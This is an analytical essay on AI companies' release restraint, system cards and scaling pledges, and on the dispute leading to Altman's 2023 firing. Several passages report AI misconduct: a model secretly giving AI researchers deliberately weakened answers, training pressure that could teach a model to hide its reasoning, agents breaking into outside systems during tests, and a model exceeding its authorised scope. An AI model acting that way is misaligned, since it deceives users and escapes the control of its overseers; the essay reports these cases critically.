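OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of AI capability, and so would not get a separate card. This is reasonable in part, because OpenAI already had more capable models on the market and a full round of testing for every variant would be expensive. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as frontier. Its explanation also resembles the CSET paper's guess about ChatGPT, that the underlying model was nothing new. ChatGPT turned out to matter a great deal even though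 it was a new product built on an older model.

The cards are also incomplete in ways that suit the companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it withheld details of how it had built the model and its dataset, citing competition and safety. Safety may be an honest reason for secrecy, but a careless company would cite it too. In *OpenAI*, a May 2024 assessment of GPT-4's transparency, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models awarded a point for OpenAI's account of how it curated its data. It awarded none for data augmentation, such as adding synthetic text, because OpenAI had not disclosed whether it did any. Training data was the first item in the CSET paper's list of what a company should reveal, so by that standard the GPT-4 release delivered only part of the signal.

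Anthropic made a more painful disclosure in June 2026, when it revealed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would sometimes give AI researchers and developers deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology, where users saw a notice and a less powerful model took over. Anthropic estimated the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a person asks or say that it won't.

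Anthropic drew the criticism by disclosing a restriction that users might never have discovered on their own. The disclosure is better evidence of candour than most of what appears in a system card, since a company that cared only about its image would have left it out. But the candour was limited, because users still got no warning when they typed a question.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contained similar admissions, several of which the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) listed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had once let unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents use sensitive resources, and it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Quite often, it had also let grading in training put pressure on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it is doing. Publishing these lapses was a costly signal of the company's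 honesty, but the lapses reflect badly on the care that the CSET authors thought it had shown by delaying Claude.

### Restraint after Claude

Some people took Anthropic's early caution to mean that it would never push the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the allegation that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier systems.

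An impression given in private is a very weak commitment, because outsiders cannot check the wording and the speaker can always say the listener misunderstood. The public evidence, Anthropic's delay and its March 2023 explanation, suggested only that the company did not want to be the first to show people what a more powerful system could do. Even that expectation was hard to maintain once Anthropic was releasing models at the frontier.

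Anthropic made a much firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, a month before the CSET paper. The policy was a clear attempt by the company to tie its own hands. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, described its core as a commitment to stop building AI tools if Anthropic believed they had become more capable than it could control.

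Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone, because less careful ones carry on and end up with the most powerful systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot could do now. She also thought it was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

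The policy was specific enough for people to notice the change, and Anthropic received some criticism. The company evidently expected the criticism to hurt less than pausing while its competitors moved ahead. It also didn't technically have to break the promise, since it had written the policy and could rewrite it. Such a promise would be more binding if someone outside the company had to agree to any change.

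The revised policy looks a lot like what Anthropic did in 2022. The company held Claude back while nobody else had a comparable product on the market, and launched it once somebody did. The delay was decent evidence that Anthropic will hold back when it is ahead, but it ended as soon as the company lost its lead, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do when level or behind. *Decoding Intentions* mentions this condition but draws a broader conclusion about Anthropic's commitment to safety.

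### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, in April 2026. It said Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser, and it offered the model to around forty companies instead of the public. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reported that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the model on the day of the announcement.

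This time the restraint was public, which makes it a proper signal but also gives the company more to gain from it. Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell advertises its power, and Anthropic filed to list its shares less than two months later. OpenAI had used the same tactic in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Tech Trenches noted that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and that Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the public case for withholding it.

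Other limits on release that summer reveal little about either company, because the government requested them and both careful and careless companies have reasons to comply. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had already called on developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release.

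Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in June under pressure from the Trump administration, which objected that users could get around its safeguards. According to thezvi's account in *AI #173*, which was sympathetic to the company, the supposed workaround was to ask Fable to fix a piece of code, which led it to find weaknesses that older models could also easily identify. Amodei had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. He may have been right, but the suspension isn't evidence of Anthropic's restraint, because the company argued against it.

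Both companies also stopped some work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Almost any company would stop for a while after an embarrassing public accident, whatever it thought about safety.

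OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a launch it had planned for October. Of the two companies' decisions in 2026, this is perhaps the closest to what the CSET paper had praised in Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then and already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it was giving up only an upgrade.

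A company can also withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's August Risk Report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that would be used only internally. A developer that uses such a model to build the next one loses sales but may work faster, in which case withholding the model would not slow a race. Anthropic also kept using Claude in-house in 2022, though it said this was for safety research.

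### What the independent scores measure

Stanford researchers also tried to compare the companies systematically in October 2023, the month of the CSET paper. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. OpenAI got 48 points for GPT-4 and Anthropic got 36 for Claude 2. OpenAI, the company the CSET authors criticised, therefore did better on disclosure, which is the purpose of a system card.

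Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from a later edition in December 2025, gave Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquired its training data. The explanation, in the Claude 4 system card, listed public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and data that Anthropic had generated itself. A company earns such a point by disclosing its practice, regardless of whether the practice is good or the company has kept any promise.

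The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, assesses companies' conduct more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C. That supports the CSET paper's ranking, but the margin was small and both grades were low. The experts awarded the grades before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

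Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) tested promises more directly, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They took eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, turned them into a detailed checklist, and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This method has its own bias, because a company that keeps a promise without disclosing it gets no credit. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model, so Anthropic's delay of Claude would have earned it no points.

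## What did Altman and Toner dispute in the weeks before the firing?

Altman thought the CSET paper had damaged OpenAI, while Toner considered it academic analysis. They argued about it soon after it appeared in October 2023. By mid-November, Altman had tried to get Toner off the board, and some of her colleagues believed he had invented support for her removal.

Journalists' accounts of the dispute in November and December 2023 relied on one email and anonymous sources. In 2025, several of those involved gave depositions, which are sworn answers to lawyers' questions outside court, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, and he claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable mission he had helped fund. The depositions deserve more weight because lying in one is a crime, but the witnesses were recalling events from two years earlier, and the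 lawyers wanted answers that would help their own side.

### The meeting and the email

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper a few weeks before the board dismissed him, and then emailed colleagues about it. Metz, Mickle and Isaac saw the email and reported on it in The New York Times within a week of the firing. Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising those of Anthropic, its biggest rival. He thought this was dangerous for the company, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. He also told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner.

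Most of this, including the words "dangerous" and "reprimanded", is the reporters' paraphrase; they quoted only two sentences directly. The email is unsworn, but Altman wrote it before the board fired him, so it is good evidence of what he thought at the time, or at least of what he wanted colleagues to think. It is weaker evidence of how the meeting went. Other early coverage, such as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, repeated the Times report, so it is not independent confirmation.

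A regulator would have learned little from the paper, since the FTC investigation concerned data, the paper's criticism of OpenAI was mostly about hype and haste, and the copyright complaints it mentioned were already public. But Altman's complaint about the FTC had some force, because criticism that is routine from a think tank can look like an admission when a director of the company has signed it. Altman made much the same point in his email when he wrote, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." In the parts that the Times reported, he referred to damage but gave no example, and he did not claim that anything in the paper was false.

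The praise for Anthropic may also have bothered Altman because its founders had reportedly tried to remove him. Three people told Metz and colleagues that the founders had gone to OpenAI's board to try to push him out before they left the company. Anthropic denied that there had been any such attempt when its founders left. The reported parts of Altman's email do not mention this, so the explanation is only a guess.

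Toner defended the paper as academic work about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI. This describes the whole paper fairly, since two of its three case studies concern governments. But Altman was complaining about the third case study, and academic work can also damage a company. He wrote that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

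Toner probably apologised to the board, though only in a limited way. Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker in December 2023 that she defended herself and later apologised for not anticipating how people might see the paper. He gave no source for the apology, and his account is not sworn testimony. Metz and colleagues reported only her defence, but the two accounts are compatible, since she could stand by the paper and still regret that it had caught her colleagues off guard.

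### From the paper to her seat

Senior people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should leave, according to one unnamed participant cited by Metz and colleagues. Sutskever later confirmed his own role under oath in his deposition of 1 October 2025 (transcript pages 303 and 304). He recalled discussing with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether he had supported the idea, he answered that "at least at one point" he had "expressed support".

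He remembered that the paper had praised Anthropic, but not what its criticism was or the specifics of his conversation with Altman. He had found it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". Eddy had just asked him about Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so Anthropic would probably have been on his mind already. His recollection is therefore weak evidence that praise for a rival had upset OpenAI's leaders more than the criticism had.

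Sutskever's support for removing Toner is odd, because he also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam", and Toner was one of the directors he would need. Toner said in sworn video testimony, reported by Fortune (2026), that the process that led to the firing began when Sutskever reached out. So at some point he backed her removal and also approached the independent directors about Altman.

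The order of these events is uncertain. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations told Metz and colleagues that Sutskever sided against Altman shortly after the talks about removing Toner. Toner said in an unsworn 2024 interview, reported by Hetzner, that directors were already discussing Altman's dismissal when he tried to push her out.

Sutskever may have changed his mind, or he may have been telling Altman what Altman wanted to hear. He kept the independent directors' discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", and defending Toner too firmly might have made Altman suspicious. The phrase "expressed support" is consistent with the second explanation. But Sutskever did not give that explanation himself, and his disapproval of the paper sounds genuine.

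Altman had already tried to move another independent director, D'Angelo, off the board that year. Toner described the episode in her deposition, which Heath (2026) quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors.

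The directors had already agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora did not train such models, so Toner objected. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about this first, and the matter seemed to go away. She testified that she later learned Altman had never tried to solve the communication problem and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models.

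Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director. She is not a neutral judge of their motives, but her account shows that Altman would propose that a director should leave and ask the others whether they agreed, without calling a vote. Toner's paper did not break the rule on conflicts either, since writing favourably about Anthropic did not make her closely involved with it. That may be why Altman, in his email about her, raised damage to the company rather than a conflict of interest.

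### What McCauley was supposed to have said

According to Duhigg's report, which The Decoder summarised, Altman approached the other directors individually about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Duhigg's source, a person familiar with the board's discussions, accused Altman of playing directors off against each other by lying about what their colleagues thought. Duhigg did not name the directors Altman had allegedly misrepresented.

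A person familiar with Altman's perspective told Duhigg that Altman admitted having been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. Both sides therefore agreed that Altman had tried to get Toner off the board, but disagreed about whether he had been dishonest in doing so.

In The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, Keach Hagey named the people involved. According to thezvi's summary of her account in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the paper, but McCauley had said no such thing. Thezvi is partisan, since he had long argued that Altman deserved to lose his job. Hagey's article was an excerpt from her book on Altman and drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. None of the interviews was under oath. Duhigg's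 source may have been among the insiders, so the two reports may not be independent.

In the part of McCauley's sworn deposition that Heath quoted, a lawyer went through incidents that might have led to the firing, including Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board". McCauley answered "Yes". She was agreeing with a lawyer's description rather than giving her own account, but she knew firsthand what she had said about Toner.

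McCauley could speak from direct knowledge about only one of the allegation's two parts, though, which was whether she had said that Toner should leave. Sutskever would know whether Altman told him that she had, but he did not mention McCauley when Eddy asked him about Toner's removal. The evidence that Altman told him this is Hagey's reporting and whatever McCauley had heard from colleagues.

McCauley's testimony at the trial in May 2026 probably added nothing new on this point. Piedmont Exedra reported that the jury watched segments of her video deposition, presumably the one Heath had quoted. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* said that Altman had lied to another director about McCauley's intention to remove Toner. That is a stronger claim than the transcript supports, because a director can think a colleague ought to leave without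 intending to vote her out.

Altman gave sworn testimony the same month. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He also refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

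Miscommunication could explain the McCauley episode. Perhaps she grumbled about the paper, and Altman, who wanted Toner gone, took her to mean more than she did. That explanation is less convincing if he really quoted her as saying that Toner should "obviously" leave. Altman's general denial does little to settle the question because it omits his own account of what McCauley told him.

Altman probably did misreport McCauley's view. She testified to it under oath, and the complaint that he had misquoted directors was published by December 2023, before Musk first sued in February 2024. But the directors already had a reason to justify the firing by then, and it is harder to establish that Altman knew what he was saying was false. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. This did not settle the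 dispute, because the claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission and the court could reject them without deciding who was right about McCauley.

### What one seat was worth

If the rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, removing Toner against her will would have taken the votes of four of the six directors. Altman and Brockman had two votes, and Sutskever's would have made three. The fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley. D'Angelo was unlikely to vote for it, since Altman and Brockman had tried to get him off the board in April.

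That left McCauley, whose view Altman allegedly misreported. If Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner out, he could count four votes for removal, including his own. Toner might also have resigned quietly, without a vote, if she heard that even her allies wanted her gone. This is an inference from the number of votes, and none of the accounts of the dispute describes Altman counting them this way.

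Toner's seat mattered more because the directors could not agree on who should fill the three already vacant. Metz and colleagues reported that the directors vetted four candidates for one position but could not choose. According to Heath, OpenAI considered four AI safety experts for the board: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled in these discussions and generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups.

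One of Altman's suggestions was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. McCauley testified that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor, and that she thought Taylor had raised concerns about his own many connections to Altman. Another possibility was Will Hurd, who had left the board earlier in the year. Toner said in her deposition that Altman expected Hurd to come back and suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's political campaign. Altman dropped the idea after all three independent directors told him it seemed very inappropriate.

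The table compares what each side could have done with Toner on the board, with her seat empty, and with an Altman supporter in her place. It assumes that every decision needed a majority of the sitting directors, and that Altman and Brockman always voted as one bloc and the independent directors as another. Sutskever could vote with either bloc.

| Toner's seat | Majority needed | If Sutskever sides with Altman and Brockman | If Sutskever sides with the independent directors |
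|---|---|---|---|
| Toner stays | 4 of 6 | 3 votes: they cannot appoint a director | 4 votes: they can dismiss Altman |
| Seat left empty | 3 of 5 | 3 votes: they can appoint a director | 3 votes: they can dismiss Altman |
| A supporter of Altman takes it | 4 of 6 | 4 votes: they can appoint a director | 3 votes: they cannot dismiss Altman |

Removing Toner would not have protected Altman by itself, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would still have been a majority of the remaining five directors and could have dismissed him. But it would have broken the deadlock over appointments if Sutskever had voted with Altman on those. One new director loyal to Altman would then have denied the other three the majority they needed to dismiss him. Duhigg wrote that Altman was asking directors about replacing Toner, which would have helped him much more than leaving her seat empty.

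Real directors are less predictable than the ones in the table. A new director proposed by Altman would have owed a fiduciary duty to the nonprofit and might have turned against him, as Sutskever did. Altman may also have wanted Toner gone simply because he was angry about the paper.

Altman's opponents had a reason to hurry. They needed all four of their votes, and one of the four had recently backed Toner's removal. If a supporter of Altman had replaced her, they would have been one vote short. That they reasoned this way is an inference. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process had been rushed, but he blamed the board's inexperience.

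## Why did the board remove Altman, and how much did the paper matter?

OpenAI's board gave one reason for removing Altman in its statement of 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. The statement gave no examples and did not mention the CSET paper.

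The people involved have since given examples, several under oath, and most have nothing to do with the paper. By their account, directors had been losing trust in Altman for a year or more, and two executives, Sutskever and Murati, gave those directors material to act on. The quarrel over Toner's paper was one more incident and may have affected when the board removed him.

### Five days in November

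On 16 November, the day before the announcement, the directors Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Altman testified in 2026 that when they told him, they would say only that he had not been consistently candid. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's running account of the trial, reported that he warned them a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it.

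He was right about the chaos. The directors had removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay in his job, but he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers left too. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". But the directors had given employees no facts that might have persuaded them, and without an explanation, people outside the company came up with conspiracy theories.

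That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. According to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He was "very unhappy" about the idea but found the other directors "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

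Toner confirmed in her testimony that the directors had discussed a merger and the possibility of Dario Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive. She described it as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

The order of events suggests that the directors were improvising when they proposed a merger to Anthropic. They had just named Murati interim chief executive and promised to search for a permanent one. If they had removed Altman in order to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have asked Anthropic first and learned about the obstacles in time. The proposal nevertheless looked like confirmation to anyone who already suspected Toner of favouring Anthropic, and her good opinion of the company may have made a merger more attractive to her than it was to Sutskever.

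By Sunday Altman was at OpenAI's offices negotiating his return, with support from Microsoft and other investors. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. By then Murati was helping Altman. They exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, and she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner's reply became one of the best-known remarks of the crisis. Sutskever testified that she said something to the effect that it would be consistent, but even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that point.

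The remark made some legal sense, because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose, and a charity may sometimes serve its purpose better by losing a subsidiary than by keeping it. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December that an OpenAI lawyer had disagreed, warning her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her duties if she did not resign immediately (summarised in Fortune, 2023). Whatever the legal merits, telling executives that their company might be expendable was unlikely to win them over.

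On Monday 20 November Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Murati was the first of more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, to sign a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. They complained about how the directors had dismissed Altman and about the decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

Sutskever also signed. In testimony that Heath quoted, he later said he changed his mind because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He owned about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares but testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

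Without the support of Sutskever or the staff, the other three directors had little leverage. They reached a deal late on 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

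### The complaints about Altman's candour

Toner gave her first long account of the firing in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Hetzner reported her saying that they had not acted sooner because Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that the four directors concluded they could not believe him only after years of these explanations.

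McCauley's deposition gives a longer list. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. The table also includes the startup fund, which was not among the six. Several of the incidents involve a safety board that reviewed OpenAI's models before release.

| Complaint about Altman | Evidence for it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley and Zilis | OpenAI expected the release to attract little attention |
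| He did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | Sworn testimony from Toner | Altman testified that he held it temporarily, for tax reasons |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had not | McCauley's deposition, and Toner's broader complaint in 2024 | McCauley was agreeing with a lawyer's brief description |
| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that lacked safety board review | McCauley's deposition | Same as above |
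| He said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety board review | McCauley's deposition, based on screenshots | The directors had this second-hand |
| He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Depositions of Toner and McCauley | He may simply have preferred other candidates |
| He misreported McCauley's view on whether Toner should leave | McCauley's deposition and Toner's account | Altman attributes the firing to misunderstandings |

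The ChatGPT complaint has the broadest support because Zilis, who had left the board months before the firing and had no part in it, backed it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), also covering the trial for The Verge, reported her testimony that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She has children with Musk, so she is not neutral, but she had sent Altman a friendly message after the directors removed him. It is less clear that the silence was dishonest, because OpenAI had expected a low-key release and Altman might honestly have thought it too minor to report.

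The startup fund is harder to explain away. Toner testified that D'Angelo learned of the issue by chance, when founders and investors at a dinner asked him how the fund was structured. He emailed Altman and the other directors, and the replies showed that Altman owned it. This mattered because Altman was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified in 2026 that he never received money from the fund, and that he held it because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. That may be a good reason for owning the fund, but it does not explain why he failed to tell the board.

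Three of the complaints concern safety reviews, yet Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the firing was about trust and not AI safety. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the reviews, whether or not the models were dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, likewise held that a board could not accept a false claim that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

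Newspapers suggested at the time that a research breakthrough called Q\* had frightened the directors. Toner denied that any technical advance led to the decision, and none of the incidents that McCauley confirmed involved one.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's material persuaded the independent directors that Altman's executives had the same complaint. After some discussions with Sutskever, they asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. He sent the three directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives, and setting them against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He testified that he had thought Altman should be dismissed. He wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

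In April 2026, Ronan Farrow reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of annotated messages and documents for the board. The two page counts may differ because the larger one includes the Brockman memo, but this is a guess.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, that he had done little checking. In the memo, he alleged that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had earlier pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, and when he was deposed he still did not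 know whether the model had gone through the review.

When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The memo had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had spoken to them.

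These admissions show that the directors relied on a poor investigation, but not that the memo was wrong. A screenshot records what somebody wrote, even if it leaves out the context. Murati also repeated the central complaint under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quoted her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had already put a list of criticisms to Altman in a document dated 30 September 2022, so she did not invent the grievance after the event. In that document, she asked him to bring concerns to her directly because she did not want to learn about them from other people.

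Sutskever also had first-hand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That episode also gave him a personal motive, because Altman reportedly reduced his role in October 2023, around the time the CSET paper appeared. A demotion could have made him readier to act, but it cannot explain why he began to consider removing Altman, which he said he did at least a year before the firing.

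### What did Murati want?

Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that Murati had taken her concerns to the board herself in the weeks before the firing. Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision, and that Murati afterwards showed no interest in telling her own team so. Toner thought Murati could have made the decision legitimate by backing it, but "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow".

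Murati, however, described her concerns as "completely management related", and in her testimony she criticised the directors' process as neither trustworthy nor transparent. She also said that the firing had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could consistently think that Altman was a bad manager and that the way the board dismissed him was worse, particularly if she had complained in the hope that the board would make him change. Even so, she was the first to sign a letter demanding that the directors resign, and employees reading it could not have known that the directors had acted partly on her evidence.

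Her role means the CSET paper probably mattered less. The parts of Sutskever's memo that Eddy went through with him were about Altman's treatment of executives such as Murati, Pachocki and, years earlier, Dario and Daniela Amodei. These grievances would have existed even if Toner had never written about OpenAI.

### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the promised investigation and in December 2023 chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. By March 2024 the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

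WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had led to the firing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the firm had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have "mandated" his dismissal.

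"Mandated" is a high standard, because a board is rarely obliged to dismiss a chief executive. It may reasonably dismiss one whose word it no longer trusts, even when it doesn't have to. The finding therefore leaves open whether the directors made a defensible choice.

Taylor told reporters that, according to the review, the old directors had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024). *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) noted that the review also faulted them for acting without letting Altman respond to their concerns. The good-faith finding is the most useful part because Taylor, who had replaced those directors and supported Altman, had little reason to flatter them.

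The rest is difficult to weigh, since OpenAI published only a summary. According to Farrow, no written report ever came out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Zilis testified that she was most concerned that the firm had not told the public what had really happened. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary whether WilmerHale examined the alleged misstatement about McCauley, or whom it believed.

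Taylor and Summers defended the review at the end of May 2024 in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had just argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. The two new directors rejected their account of events at OpenAI, relied on WilmerHale's findings, and wrote that Altman had been forthcoming in their own dealings with him. Their experience is evidence of his candour, but it comes from a period when he knew that lawyers were investigating it, and it does not address the specific complaints about 2022 and 2023.

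Their independence is also in dispute. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make impartial decisions about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the firing. When Eddy asked, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he was not a disinterested witness.

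### What the 2026 trial added

The jury in Musk's lawsuit heard testimony from most of the main people involved in May 2026, some in person and others by video. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any single act, had led to the firing. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which included lies, resistance to oversight, and warnings from senior executives. She said staff had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

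OpenAI's lawyers focused on how the directors had carried out the removal. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Hearing from Altman, at least, would have been a simple way to check whether Murati's material was misleading. The directors presumably decided against it because he would have used the warning to stop them.

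Altman described the problem as "misunderstandings". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted his denial: "I was not trying to deceive the board." A misunderstanding could explain each incident, but this explanation becomes less convincing the more people misunderstood him. Sutskever's account partly depended on Murati's, though, so the witnesses were not all independent.

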